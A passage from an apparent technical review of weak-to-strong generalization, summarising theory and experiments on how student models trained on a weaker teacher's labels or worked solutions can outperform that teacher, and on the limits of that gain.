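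Mulgund and Pabbaraju tried this on four language datasets, with GPT-2 as the teacher, its three larger versions as students, and 100 classifiers on top of each student. Every student had a lower test loss than the teacher. As the students got larger, their misfit rose and their loss fell, as the theory predicts. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, and under the theorem it should exceed the gain by at most a small error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute much of this to the assumption that the student can represent the correct answers, which was false here, since even students trained on correct labels had a substantial loss. Gain and misfit agreed much better when they measured error against the best strong model's predictions instead of the true labels. This supports the theorem, although developers care about error against the true labels.

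The theory predicts that students gain more when they disagree more with their teachers, and other experiments support the direction of this effect. For example, the confidence loss that Burns and colleagues used helped mainly by making students copy fewer mistakes. The theory is less reliable for full fine-tuning, which changes the representation as well as the last layer. A large model trained this way can probably represent most of its teacher's mistakes, and Burns and colleagues saw students start to learn those mistakes when training went on too long. For such students, some of the gain must come from the order in which they learn patterns. The theorem doesn't cover this order because it describes only the end of training, when the student has already found its closest match.

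### Consistent answers to similar questions

The student in the essay example had to treat two essays identically. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) uses a looser condition. For most inputs, the student has to give the same answer to the input as it gives to most of that input's neighbours. The neighbours of a text might be its paraphrases.

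Suppose ten film reviews say roughly the same thing in different words, and the teacher labels nine correctly and one incorrectly. A student that gives all ten the same answer matches nine labels if that answer is right and only one if it is wrong, so training pushes it toward the right answer for all ten. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan call this pseudolabel correction (a pseudolabel is another name for a weak label). If the teacher mislabels seven of the ten, though, the same student learns the wrong answer for all of them, including the three the teacher got right.

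Consistency also helps on examples that have no labels, an effect called coverage expansion. Labels may be missing because the teacher declined to answer or because a developer threw away the teacher's less confident answers. If an unlabelled review paraphrases several correctly labelled ones, a consistent student will tend to give it their label.

Both effects depend on how the mistakes are distributed among the correct labels, which Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan measure by a property called expansion. For pseudolabel correction, take any sufficiently large group *U* of correctly labelled examples that the student could single out by its answers. Expansion with constant *c* means that

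$$P(\text{neighbours of } U \mid \text{mislabelled}) > c \cdot P(U \mid \text{correctly labelled})$$

If *c* is 0.8 and the group contains half of the correctly labelled examples, then more than 40% of the mislabelled examples must have a neighbour in that group. A high *c* means the mistakes are scattered among correct labels. If the mistakes form a separate cluster, *c* is low and a student can learn them without contradicting nearby correct labels.

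Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan tested this on IMDb film reviews with a crude teacher. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if it appears less often, and gives no label if the two appear equally often. A student that only counts words could reproduce this rule perfectly and learn nothing else. Their student was instead a simple classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that represents the meaning of a text. The student's errors below are from the worst of five training runs.

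| Reviews that are really | Expansion | Teacher's error | Student's error, labelled reviews | Student's error, unlabelled reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews but, on balance, none on positive ones. The theory's upper bound on the student's error, calculated from the measured expansion and the student's disagreement with the teacher's labels, was below the teacher's error for negative reviews and above it for positive ones. The student also did much better than guessing on reviews that contained neither word.

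This evidence comes from a single dataset with a two-word teacher, and the expansion values are estimates. Finding the group with the lowest expansion is computationally intractable, so the researchers used a randomised search that may have missed groups with lower expansion. They also had to generate the paraphrases with other language models, including GPT-4.

More broadly, the theory predicts that students correct scattered mistakes and learn clustered ones. Burns and colleagues found evidence for this when they artificially flipped labels: random mistakes did far less harm than the same number concentrated on the longest questions. The theory may also help explain why students of very weak teachers did so badly at chess. Moving one piece can change the best move completely, so giving similar positions similar answers is much less useful than giving paraphrases the same label. This explanation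 of the chess results is a conjecture, because nobody in these studies measured expansion for chess.

### Examples that contain an easy clue and a hard one

Neighbours can also help a student learn to use evidence that its teacher can't use at all. Suppose a review reads, "An incredible film. I bought a ticket for the next showing before the credits had finished." A weak teacher that recognises only the word "incredible" labels it positive. A stronger student can also use the second sentence, and because the label is correct, it can learn that buying another ticket is a sign of a positive review. It can then correctly label a review that contains only that sentence, which its teacher could not.

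Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, used the expansion framework to build a theory around such examples. They divide a dataset into examples with only an easy pattern, examples with only a hard pattern, and overlap examples with both. The teacher can use only the easy pattern, so its labels on hard-only examples are too unreliable to teach the student much. Easy-only examples don't contain the hard pattern, so in effect the student learns it only from the overlap examples. If 200 of 10,000 reviews are overlap examples, the student has 200 useful examples of the hard pattern, however many of the other kinds it sees.

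Real data isn't labeled as easy or hard, so Shin and colleagues estimate the division in two steps. They first set aside the examples on which the teacher has low confidence, assuming that these contain only the hard pattern. They then compare the numerical representations of the remaining examples with those of the hard-only group, and classify the most similar ones as overlap examples and the rest as easy-only.

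One simulation started with 100 easy-only and 100 hard-only examples, then added overlap examples five at a time. The student outperformed its teacher mainly on hard-only test questions, where the teacher was guessing. On easy questions, the student was at first worse than the teacher because training on bad labels for hard examples had made it less accurate, but it nearly caught up as the overlap grew.

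Shin and colleagues then used the same pair of language models as EleutherAI's replication on 19 datasets. They varied the share of estimated overlap examples in the training data from 0% to 100%, and the student's advantage over its teacher generally rose as that share increased. On some datasets the student never did better than its teacher, on others it matched or slightly exceeded the teacher, and on the most favourable ones it approached the strong ceiling.

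The effect of overlap is hard to isolate in this experiment. Where a dataset had few overlap examples, raising their share meant training on less data, which could explain some of the poor results. Raising the share probably also made the labels more accurate, because the procedure excludes low-confidence examples from the overlap group. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more accurate labels rather than from the overlap itself.

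The theory does explain two earlier results that cleaner labels cannot. Training chess models only on easy puzzles did not help them with the hardest ones, and filtering too strictly made Shi and colleagues' student worse. In both cases, the training data may have contained too few examples that connected the hard material to a correct answer.

### Noise that averages out

Students also beat teachers that are capable of the task. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the source of such a teacher's mistakes. A teacher that learned from a small number of noisy labels will have picked up some of the noise, so a different sample of labels would have led to different mistakes. The part of the error that changes from sample to sample is called the variance.

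Dong and colleagues give the example of identifying a car's make. The teacher might rely on the car's overall shape, and the student on its logo. If noise in the teacher's training data led it to mislabel certain shapes, its mistakes will be almost unrelated to logos. The student's training labels are then wrong at random with respect to logos, and with enough cars the errors average out. If both models relied on shape, the student would be trained repeatedly on the same shapes with the same wrong labels, and would learn the teacher's mistakes.

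Their formula counts the independent features, or dimensions, that each model uses for the task. Let the teacher use *d<sub>w</sub>* dimensions and the student *d<sub>s</sub>*, with an overlap of *d*<sub>shared</sub>, and let the student train on *N* weak labels. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, then

$$\frac{\text{student's variance}}{\text{teacher's variance}} = \frac{d_{\text{shared}} + \frac{d_s}{N}\,(d_w - d_{\text{shared}})}{d_w}$$

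The student inherits all of the teacher's noise in the dimensions they share, and adding more weak labels does not reduce it. In the dimensions that only the teacher uses, the noise shrinks as the number of weak labels grows. For example, if the teacher uses 200 dimensions, the student uses 100, and there are 10,000 weak labels, the student keeps about 6% of the teacher's variance when they share 10 dimensions and about 46% when they share 90.

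Dong and colleagues simulated these two levels of overlap. With 10 shared dimensions and enough weak labels, the student beat its teacher. It also beat a copy of the strong model trained directly on the teacher's small labelled set. With 90 shared dimensions, the student still beat the teacher but not this copy, so a developer in that position would do better to fine-tune the strong model directly on the labels. When the labelled set was large enough, the copy beat the student even at low overlap.

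When the researchers reduced the label noise until it was no longer the main source of the teacher's error, the student sometimes failed to beat its teacher. Averaging therefore explains only how the student avoids mistakes that come from noisy training data. It does not give the student knowledge that the teacher lacks.

The theory predicts that, among equally accurate teachers, the best is the one that least resembles the student. Some evidence from outside the simulations supports this. Dong and colleagues found that larger discrepancies between teacher and student led to better results when models estimated people's ages from photographs. They also cite a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues, which found a strong negative correlation between the similarity of two models and the gain from training one on the other's labels. The misfit theory also predicts this kind of correlation, so it doesn't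 show that variance is the cause.

#### When the teacher has overfitted

The student can reduce noise even when it uses the same features as its teacher. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) study ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. This penalty is a form of regularization that discourages the model from fitting noise. They prove that if the teacher's penalty was too small, a student with a suitable penalty can have a lower test error than the teacher.

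A student's penalty on large weights helps only when the teacher's was too weak, as a model with one weight shows. Suppose the correct weight is 1, and a teacher with no penalty learns 1 plus random noise with a variance of 1, so its expected squared error is 1. If the student's penalty halves the weight it would otherwise have learned, the student learns 0.5 plus half the noise. Its expected error is then 0.5, with 0.25 from the weight being too small on average and 0.25 from the remaining noise. But if the teacher's penalty had already halved its weight, the teacher's expected error would be 0.5, and a student that halved the weight again would have a larger expected error of about 0.63.

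Evidence from language models is mixed. Burns and colleagues found that stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, did not significantly improve the student. Stopping training early did help, and this can act like a penalty because it gives the student less time to fit the noise. Part of the student's gain over its teacher may therefore come from the teacher having overfitted a small labelled set, but adding a penalty to the student does not seem to be a dependable way to increase that gain.

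### What pretraining contributes

These explanations all hold only if the student differs from its teacher in a useful way, and with language models most of that difference comes from pretraining. Simple arithmetic shows why inaccurate labels could be enough to elicit an ability the student already has.

Suppose a student can recognise a million different features of a text, such as whether it is polite, whether it mentions an animal, and whether a claim in it is true. The teacher labels 1,000 claims as true or false and gets 70% right, with mistakes that follow no pattern. The feature for truth agrees with about 700 of the labels. An unrelated feature agrees with about 500, and the best match among a million independent ones would agree with only about 580. A student that picks the feature that best matches the labels will therefore pick truth, and can then be right far more often than its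 teacher. A student without a feature for truth would have to construct one from labels that are wrong 30% of the time.

Moniri and Hassani prove a related result for a setting where the answer depends nonlinearly on a few features of the input. The student learns the easy features from its teacher, and its own broader pretraining then lets it learn the hard ones, which the teacher cannot capture. They also show, for a version of ridge regression that penalises some weights more than others, that a student can outperform its teacher if its penalties suit the task better. Pretraining could plausibly act like these penalties by making some features much easier to use than others.

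Dong and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Aghajanyan and colleagues that better-pretrained language models tend to need fewer dimensions to learn a new task. In the variance formula, having fewer dimensions (a smaller *d<sub>s</sub>*) means that noise averages out with fewer weak labels. When Charikar and colleagues cut the pretraining data, the larger network stopped being the better student, which suggests that size is no substitute for pretraining.

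If weak labels mostly select an existing ability, then students should gain most on tasks where pretraining has made the relevant feature easy to use. The results of Burns and colleagues broadly fit this prediction, since students gained most on the language tasks, where a short prompt was often enough to bring out the ability in the largest models. The extra next-token training that helped with reward modelling may have worked by making the relevant features easier to use, though it could also have taught the student something new.

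By the same arithmetic, selection fails when the teacher's mistakes follow a pattern that the student can represent. If the teacher gets all the long claims wrong and no others, the feature "true, unless the claim is long" agrees with all 1,000 labels, 300 more than truth does, so training favors it. Pretraining also makes this failure more likely, because a model with more features can represent more of the patterns in its teacher's mistakes.

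## How large can the gain be, and can it be predicted?

The explanations for why a student avoids its teacher's mistakes do not quantify the gain, but for simple models, researchers have proved limits on it and worked out what determines its size. Most of this work concerns linear models or random-feature networks, and researchers tested it, if at all, in simulations or on small image datasets. Only two findings, one about biased labels and one about how two models' errors differ, also have evidence from language models.

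### A floor set by the teacher's error

A random-feature network has two layers. The first computes random functions of the input, called features. Training adjusts only the second layer, which takes a weighted sum of the features. A network with more features can represent more functions, so the number of features, or width, serves as a measure of strength.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrow network as the teacher and a much wider one as the student. The teacher learns from unlimited correct data, so its errors come only from having too few features. The student learns only from the teacher's labels and can still outperform it. Since neither network is pretrained, a student's larger size can be enough on its own for it to outperform its teacher.

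They also proved a limit on the gain. Measure error as the average squared difference from the correct answer, scaled so that a model that always answers zero has an error of 1. Then

$$\text{student's error} \;\ge\; \tfrac{3}{4}\,(\text{teacher's error})^2$$

A student's error cannot fall below 0.0075 if its teacher's error is 0.1, or below about 0.61 if its teacher's error is 0.9. If PGR is computed from squared error instead of accuracy, and the ceiling model makes no errors, it can be at most 0.925 for the first teacher and 0.325 for the second. So a student could remove most of a good teacher's error, but it cannot be accurate if its teacher is barely better than useless.

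An example shows where the square comes from. If the teacher's best possible fit has an error of 0.1, its answers consist of 0.9 times the correct answers plus an unrelated pattern with an average squared size of 0.09. The missing tenth of the correct answers contributes 0.1², or 0.01, to the teacher's error, and the unrelated pattern contributes the other 0.09. A student that learns the scaled-down correct answers but not the unrelated pattern has an error of 0.01, the square of the teacher's. Multiplying the student's answers by 1/0.9 would remove this error too, but training on the teacher's labels does not lead it to do so. The proven lower bound is slightly below the square because it has to hold for every level of teacher error.

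The bound holds for any student features, including those from pretraining, and for a broad class of learning rules, provided two conditions are met. Scaling down the teacher's answers must not bring them closer to the correct ones, and scaling down the student's answers must not bring them closer to the teacher's. A teacher trained to its best fit meets the first condition, and a student whose trainable weights start at zero meets the second. The bound does not cover a student that starts with a pretrained top layer, because such a student may already contain information that its teacher's labels lack. Language models usually start fine-tuning with all their layers pretrained, so the bound doesn't apply to them directly.

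It also doesn't limit accuracy, which is what most language-model experiments measure. Suppose the correct answers are 1 and −1, and a student answers 0.1 and −0.1. Its squared error is 0.81, but every answer has the right sign, so its accuracy as a classifier is 100%.

In classification, the gain can be extreme. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) studies a linear teacher that trains on a small number of correct labels and then labels a much larger set for a linear student. As the problem grows, the teacher's accuracy approaches that of random guessing, but the student's approaches 100% if it has enough of the teacher's labels, even though it could have copied the teacher exactly. In some cases, the student would still be guessing if it had trained directly on the teacher's small set of correct labels.

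This works because the feature that determines the correct answer stands out much more in the student's representation than in the teacher's. The weak labels contain a faint trace of that feature, and the student can detect it given enough labels. Wu and Sahai assume that the features follow a Gaussian distribution and that the student's representation already emphasises the feature that determines the answer. Whether a language model's representation does so depends on the task.

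### Stopping before the student catches up with the mistakes

In Medvedev and colleagues' networks, the student gains only if training stops early. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) derives formulas for the student's error at every stopping time. The paper assumes an infinitely wide student, which can represent all of its teacher's mistakes, unlike the students in the misfit theorem.

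The student learns different components of the teacher's labels at different speeds. After training for a time *t*, it has absorbed a fraction

$$1 - e^{-\psi t}$$

of each component, where ψ is larger for components that the features make easy to learn. Suppose the correct pattern has a ψ of 1 and the teacher's mistakes have a ψ of 0.01. At *t* = 5, the student has learned 99.3% of the correct pattern and 4.9% of the mistakes. At *t* = 500, it has learned essentially all of the correct pattern, but also 99.3% of the mistakes. If training never stops, the student ends up with exactly its teacher's error.

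This could explain why Burns and colleagues saw students improve and then get worse during training. The best time to stop depends on the target. When all parts of the target are equally complex, stopping at the right time reduces the student's error to roughly the square of the teacher's, so the limit Medvedev and colleagues proved is close to the best possible.

Targets that mix simple and complex patterns are harder. In an example from Oliveira and Paquette, the target is mostly a simple pattern, with a small amount of a more complex one. The teacher has enough features for the simple pattern but not for the complex one, so its labels almost entirely omit the complex one. As the number of input dimensions *d* grows, the errors of the teacher and the best possible student both fall in proportion to 1/*d*. The student can improve on the teacher by some constant factor, but it can't recover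 the missing pattern no matter when training stops.

In a second example, the teacher can represent both patterns, but the student would need to stop training at a different time for each. By the time it has learned the small complex pattern, it has also begun to copy the teacher's mistakes on the simple one. The teacher's error falls as *d*<sup>−3</sup> and the best student's as *d*<sup>−5</sup>, while squaring the teacher's error would give *d*<sup>−6</sup>. The student still gains a lot, but less than it would if it could learn each pattern separately.

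Oliveira and Paquette conclude that a student can suppress the part of its teacher's error that comes from the teacher's particular random features, but cannot recover what the teacher was unable to represent. Their formulas assume, without proof, that the networks' features behave like Gaussian ones, though simulations closely match the formulas. The conclusion also assumes that the student gets information only from the weak labels. A pretrained language model also has information from pretraining, which helps the student in Moniri and Hassani's proof learn hard features.

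### Whether the student's error falls faster with more data

A model's error often follows a scaling law, falling in proportion to *n*<sup>−γ</sup>, where *n* is the number of training examples. A student could improve on its teacher by a constant factor, for example by always having half the teacher's error, or it could have a larger exponent γ. A larger exponent helps much more when data are plentiful. If the teacher's error is *n*<sup>−1/4</sup> and the student's is *n*<sup>−1/2</sup>, the student's error is 10 times smaller at 10,000 examples (0.01 versus 0.1) and 100 times smaller at 100 million (0.0001 versus 0.01).

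Two results for different kinds of regression appear to conflict on whether weak-to-strong training can improve the exponent. Ildiz and colleagues (2025) showed that in linear regression with no penalty on large weights (ridgeless regression), training on a teacher's labels can beat training on correct labels but cannot change the exponent. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* that a student's exponent can be better than its teacher's when both models have random features and a ridge penalty.

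Both results are right, partly because in the second the student can adjust its penalty as the data grow, which a ridgeless student cannot do because it has no penalty. Moniri and Hassani showed that this adjustment lets the student filter out noise that an overfitted teacher has learned.

The comparisons also differ, because Wu and colleagues compare the student with the teacher it actually had, which may have been badly tuned. They also prove that the best exponent any student can reach equals the best a teacher can reach by training on correct labels with a well-chosen width and penalty. If the teacher is optimally tuned, the student cannot improve the exponent. So neither group found that weak labels allow a better exponent than well-tuned training on correct ones.

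For targets that aren't too smooth, the best exponent is

$$\gamma^* = \frac{2\alpha r}{1 + 2\alpha r}$$

where α describes how quickly the features fall off in strength and *r*, which is at most 1 here, describes how much the target relies on the strong ones. If α is 2 and *r* is 0.5, then γ* is 2/3, and a thousand times as much data cuts the error by a factor of 100. A teacher with far too weak a penalty may get no lasting benefit from the extra data, because its error stops falling. Its student can still reach the exponent of 2/3 with a suitable width and penalty, and as many weak labels as the teacher had correct ones. A developer who can retrain the teacher could reach the same exponent by fixing the teacher's penalty, so this kind of gain is most useful when the teacher is someone else's model.

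A student's error can go to zero while its teacher's doesn't without contradicting the limit that Medvedev and colleagues proved, because an overfitted teacher does not meet the conditions for that limit. An overfitted teacher's answers contain so much noise that scaling them down would bring them closer to the truth. The answers of Medvedev and colleagues' teacher have no such noise and fall short of the truth.

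Wu and colleagues also found better exponents in what they call bias-dominated settings, where label noise is not the main source of the teacher's error. The student can improve the exponent even if the teacher's own training labels had no noise. This seems to conflict with Oliveira and Paquette's conclusion that students gain only by suppressing variance.

The two papers conflict because they define "bias" differently. Wu and colleagues count only the error caused by label noise as variance and call everything else bias. Oliveira and Paquette have no label noise, and their variance is the part of the error that depends on which random features the teacher received. Wu and colleagues would count that part as bias. Neither paper draws this connection, but it fits the conditions for the bias-dominated gain well. The student has to be wider than its teacher, and the gain disappears when both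 have unlimited features, because the random choice of features then makes no difference. The gain also disappears when the student has unlimited weak labels, because its penalty then has no effect, much like training Oliveira and Paquette's student without stopping.

In both analyses, the student gains by leaving out mistakes and does not recover anything its teacher missed. Wu and colleagues' proofs imply that a student with a better exponent effectively learns fewer components of the target than its teacher did. They checked their formulas with simulations and with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but not with language models. Researchers have measured scaling laws for distilling language models, but mainly to decide how to divide computation between teacher and student.

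### Biased labels stay biased

Adding more weak labels averages out random errors, but not errors that always go in the same direction. If a thermometer reads two degrees too high, the average of a million readings will still be two degrees too high. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for training on weak labels.

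In their account of fine-tuning, a language model first infers which hidden concept a question calls for, such as a particular kind of task, and then answers accordingly. Fine-tuning is supposed to change how often the model uses each concept. The weak labels contain information about the right mixture of concepts, but they also have a bias that depends on the concept. The strong model's original data favour the wrong mixture.

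Somerstep and colleagues prove that a student trained on a blend of the original data and the weak labels does not generally converge to the truth, which statisticians call inconsistency. The biases in the two sources set a minimum error that more examples cannot reduce, though the student may still beat its teacher.

They find the same problem with label refinement, in which the strong model is given several questions with the weak model's answers and then writes new answers to use as training labels. The examples help it infer the intended concept but usually leave some uncertainty, so it bases some of the new labels on the wrong concept.

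The data contains the information needed to correct the bias. Somerstep and colleagues describe an idealised procedure that estimates the effect of the hidden concepts and undoes it, and it converges to the truth. The procedure requires knowing the mathematical form of the models' answers, so it may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. But it shows that better methods could in principle learn more from the same weak labels.

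In their experiment with language models, GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from its weak teachers on GSM8K. Refined labels worked better, but not as well as answers from a capable model. The results fit the theory, though they do not show that bias was the cause. Shi and colleagues nearly closed the gap on the same problems by selecting among a weak model's labels, so a task may still be learnable even if plain training fails.

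Wu and Sahai reached the opposite conclusion about large numbers of weak labels because they made different assumptions about the errors. Their teacher's mistakes are spread across many features, each less prominent to the student than the correct one. In Somerstep and colleagues' model, the student can learn the teacher's bias as easily as the truth. To predict the value of more labels, a developer would need to know which assumption better fits their own teacher's errors.

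### The best teacher depends on the student

The misfit theorem implies that a less accurate teacher can produce a better student if the student can represent less of that teacher's error. A student that could represent all of both teachers' errors would do better with the more accurate teacher.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) develops this into a theory of how to choose among teachers. The theory covers students whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels, such as a linear layer trained on a fixed representation. For a student that finds the closest fit its representation allows, the gain is the part of the teacher's error that the student cannot represent, minus the error the student would have even with correct labels.

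A developer cannot always calculate this gain without correct labels, however many unlabelled questions are available. Li and Cai show this with an example that uses three independent coin flips, *u*, *z* and *v*, each equal to 1 or −1. The teacher answers 2*u* + *z* + *v*. The student can use *u* and *z* but not *v*, so it learns to answer 2*u* + *z*. The correct answer follows one of two rules, and the developer doesn't know which:

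| Correct answer | Teacher's error | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u*/2 + *v* | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 |
| −(*u*/2 + *v*) | 11.25 | 8.25 | +3 |

The questions, the teacher's answers and the student's answers are identical in the two worlds, yet training makes the student worse than its teacher in one and better in the other. The misfit is 1 in both, because student and teacher differ only by *v*, which has an average square of 1. The misfit theorem would give a gain of 1 if the student could represent the correct answer, but it can't, because the correct answer depends on *v*.

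The larger gain also comes with the larger error. The student is 3 points better than its teacher in the second world only because the teacher is so bad there. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.25 in both worlds, so the example isn't a realistic picture of a useful teacher, though it does prove that the gain can be ambiguous.

If the developer knows that these are the only two possibilities, a single error-free correct label settles the matter. The correct answers in the two worlds are always opposite and never zero. Without that knowledge, the developer can estimate the gain from the average of the correct answer multiplied by *v*:

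$$\text{gain} = 1 - 2 \times \text{average}(\text{correct answer} \times v)$$

In the first world, 16 correct labels would give an estimate of about −1 with a standard error of 0.25, which is enough to tell that the gain is negative. Noisy labels would require a larger sample.

Li and Cai prove that the number of correct labels needed to tell whether a gain is positive or negative depends partly on how close that gain is to zero. The number needed to choose among *m* teachers depends on at most *m* − 1 unknown quantities and not on the size of the student's representation, so a large student does not automatically require many correct labels. But the proof does not cover full fine-tuning, in which the student's predictions no longer depend linearly on its labels.

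For language models, the evidence that choosing a teacher takes more than accuracy is the correlation that Goel and colleagues found, which Li and Cai also cite. The correlation can guide the choice but cannot guarantee that a particular student will improve. If a developer can get correct answers to a few hundred test questions, measuring the gain directly is safer. When accuracy is near 70%, a 400-question test has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points for each model, so it would probably detect a gain of 10 points but could easily miss a gain of 2.

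## Should worked solutions come from a weaker or a stronger model?

Developers usually use the strongest model they can afford to write worked solutions for training. But a stronger model costs more to run, so a fixed budget buys fewer solutions from it. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini et al., 2024) compared training on solutions from weaker and stronger models at equal cost. The weaker model's solutions usually produced the better trained model, as long as known answers were available to filter out mistakes.

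### Three weak attempts for the price of one strong attempt

A model with *P* parameters needs roughly 2*P* arithmetic operations to produce one token. If two models write solutions of similar length, one solution from the strong model therefore takes as much computation as *P*<sub>strong</sub>/*P*<sub>weak</sub> solutions from the weak one. Bansal and colleagues used Gemma2-27B (27 billion parameters) as the strong teacher and Gemma2-9B (9 billion) as the weak one. On a low compute budget, the strong model wrote one solution per problem and the weak model wrote three; on a high budget, they wrote ten and thirty. Bansal and colleagues discarded every solution with a wrong final answer and trained students on the rest.

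Three measures describe each dataset. Coverage is the share of problems with at least one correct solution, and diversity is the average number of different correct solutions per problem. The false-positive rate is the share of solutions with the right answer that reach it through wrong reasoning.

To estimate coverage for *k* attempts, they start from a larger pool of *M* attempts at each problem, *c* of them correct, and average this quantity over the problems:

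$$1 - \binom{M-c}{k}\Big/\binom{M}{k}$$

The subtracted term is the probability that all *k* attempts drawn from the pool are wrong. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, three draws have a 53% chance of including at least one correct attempt.

The table compares the weak model's data with the strong model's on the competition problems in MATH and the easier ones in GSM8K. The last three rows give the relative change in a student's accuracy when it trained on the weak model's data instead of the strong model's, so a change of 6% would turn a score of 30% into 31.8%.

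| | MATH, low budget | MATH, high budget | GSM8K, low budget | GSM8K, high budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | +11% | +6% | +8% | +1% |
| Diversity | +86% | +125% | +134% | +158% |
| Accuracy of Gemma-7B | +6% | +5.8% | +4.2% | +1.3% |
| Accuracy of Gemma2-9B | +3.8% | +2% | +1.5% | about 0 |
| Accuracy of Gemma2-27B | +5.8% | +4.3% | +1.2% | +1.5% |

Gemma-7B is a separate, smaller student model. The 9B model learned from its own solutions, and the 27B model learned more from a weaker model's solutions than from its own. The gains are modest, and smallest on GSM8K at the high budget, where the weaker model had almost no advantage in coverage.

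The weak model's data had 7% more false positives on MATH and 2% more on GSM8K. A false positive is a solution that reaches the right answer by wrong reasoning. One MATH problem is to find the probability that the product of three dice is 180. The dice must show a five and two sixes, which can fall in three orders, so the answer is 3/216, or 1/72. One generated solution used 1, 3 and 6 instead, whose product is 18, and still reached 1/72 because it also counted three orders. The answer filter keeps such solutions because it checks only the final answer. But when Bansal and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge the student models' reasoning, those trained on the weak model's data reached right answers by wrong reasoning no more often than the others.

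Several attempts by a weak model can produce more correct solutions than one attempt by a strong model. Suppose the strong model solves a type of problem 40% of the time and the weak model 20%. One strong attempt solves 40% of these problems and yields 0.4 correct solutions per problem. Three weak attempts solve 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, at least once and yield 0.6 correct solutions per problem. They also yield 2.4 wrong solutions per problem, but the filter removes most of those before training. With three attempts to one, the weak model produces more correct solutions whenever its success rate is above a third of the strong model's. It does worse on problems it can barely solve. If the strong model succeeds 10% of the time and the weak model 1%, three weak attempts solve only 3% of the problems.

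Two further tests support this explanation. When both models wrote one solution per problem, the strong model's data produced better students, so the weak model's advantage came from its larger number of attempts. Bansal and colleagues also took the weak model's thirty-attempt dataset and kept one correct solution per problem, which reduced diversity from 11 to 1 without changing coverage. Students trained on this version did worse than those trained on the full dataset but better than those trained on data from a single attempt per problem, so both coverage and diversity contributed.

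The advantage was larger with commercial models, which were compared at equal price instead of equal compute. In August 2024, a million output tokens cost $10.50 from Gemini 1.5 Pro and $0.30 from Gemini 1.5 Flash, so 35 Flash solutions cost the same as one Pro solution. Flash covered 81% of the MATH problems and Pro covered 61.1%. Students trained on the Flash data scored 31.6%, 14.4% and 10.9% higher in relative terms than those trained on the Pro data, from the smallest student to the largest. Training on five Flash solutions per problem, at about a seventh of the price, also beat training on one Pro solution. These results depend on Google's prices, and one solution per problem is a small dataset whichever model writes it.

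The results for programming were mixed. At the high budget, the two Gemma models covered about the same share of problems, and the seven-billion-parameter student did better when trained on the stronger model's solutions.

The compute calculation also needs updating for current reasoning models, because it assumes that both teachers write solutions of about the same length. Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer, and the number varies widely from model to model. A model with a third of the parameters that writes three times as many tokens uses about as much compute per solution as the larger model.

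### When nobody knows the answers

Without a filter, extra attempts don't change the share of solutions that are wrong. In the example above, 80% of the weak model's solutions would be wrong, compared with 60% of the strong model's, no matter how many each model wrote.

Bansal and colleagues tested this by setting aside the MATH answers. More than 65% of the Gemma solutions were wrong, as were 40% to 48% of the Gemini solutions. They then had a language model judge each solution, which lowered the share of wrong solutions to about 25% for Gemma and 23% for Gemini. With or without the judge, the stronger Gemma teacher's data now produced slightly better students than the weaker one's, but the weaker Gemini teacher's data still produced better students than the stronger one's. Without a judge, the two smaller students learned more from five Flash solutions per problem than from 35, probably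 because the larger set contained many more wrong solutions.

Many requests to a chat assistant have no single right answer to check against. On 5,000 such requests, students trained on 35 Flash responses per request again did better than students trained on one Pro response per request. The nine-billion-parameter student trained on Flash's responses scored 12.8% higher, in relative terms, on IFEval, a test of instruction following. A weak teacher apparently doesn't need a filter if most of its responses are good enough, which was true of Flash on these requests but not of Gemma2-9B on competition mathematics.

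An earlier method used agreement between models in place of the missing answers. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) used Llama2-70B as the student and several small models as teachers. The weakest teacher, Gemma-2B, scored 25.2% on GSM8K. Fine-tuning the student on all of this teacher's solutions gave 29.0%, which counts as weak-to-strong generalization. But the same student scored 56.5%, or 27.5 points higher, without any fine-tuning when its prompt contained four of the teacher's solutions.

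Their method has two stages:

1. The weak model solves each problem, and so does the strong model, with a few of the weak model's solutions in its prompt. The researchers keep only the problems on which the two final answers agree, and fine-tune the strong model on those solutions. They can repeat this with the newly trained models.
2. The improved model solves each problem several times. If one answer is common enough, the researchers treat it as correct. They pair a solution that reaches it with one that doesn't, always using the weak model's own solution as one of the two, and train the student to prefer the better one.

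With Gemma-2B as the teacher, the second stage raised the model's score from 56.0%, which was no better than prompting, to 64.5%. Another version from the first stage had reached 60.1%. In a test with a different teacher, the second stage did not raise the score when both solutions in each pair came from the strong model, so the weak model's mistakes were useful as examples of what to avoid.

The method was less reliable on harder problems. Gemma-2B scored 11.6% on MATH, and a student trained on all its solutions scored 10.0%. The two stages raised the student's score to 16.0% with one preference-training algorithm, but with another, the second stage lowered it from 14.2% to 11.6%. With newer models and the much harder OlympicArena questions, training with the method gave a score of 15.7%, compared with 12.5% for plain fine-tuning, a difference of ten correct answers on a 313-question test.

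### A weak teacher that reasons

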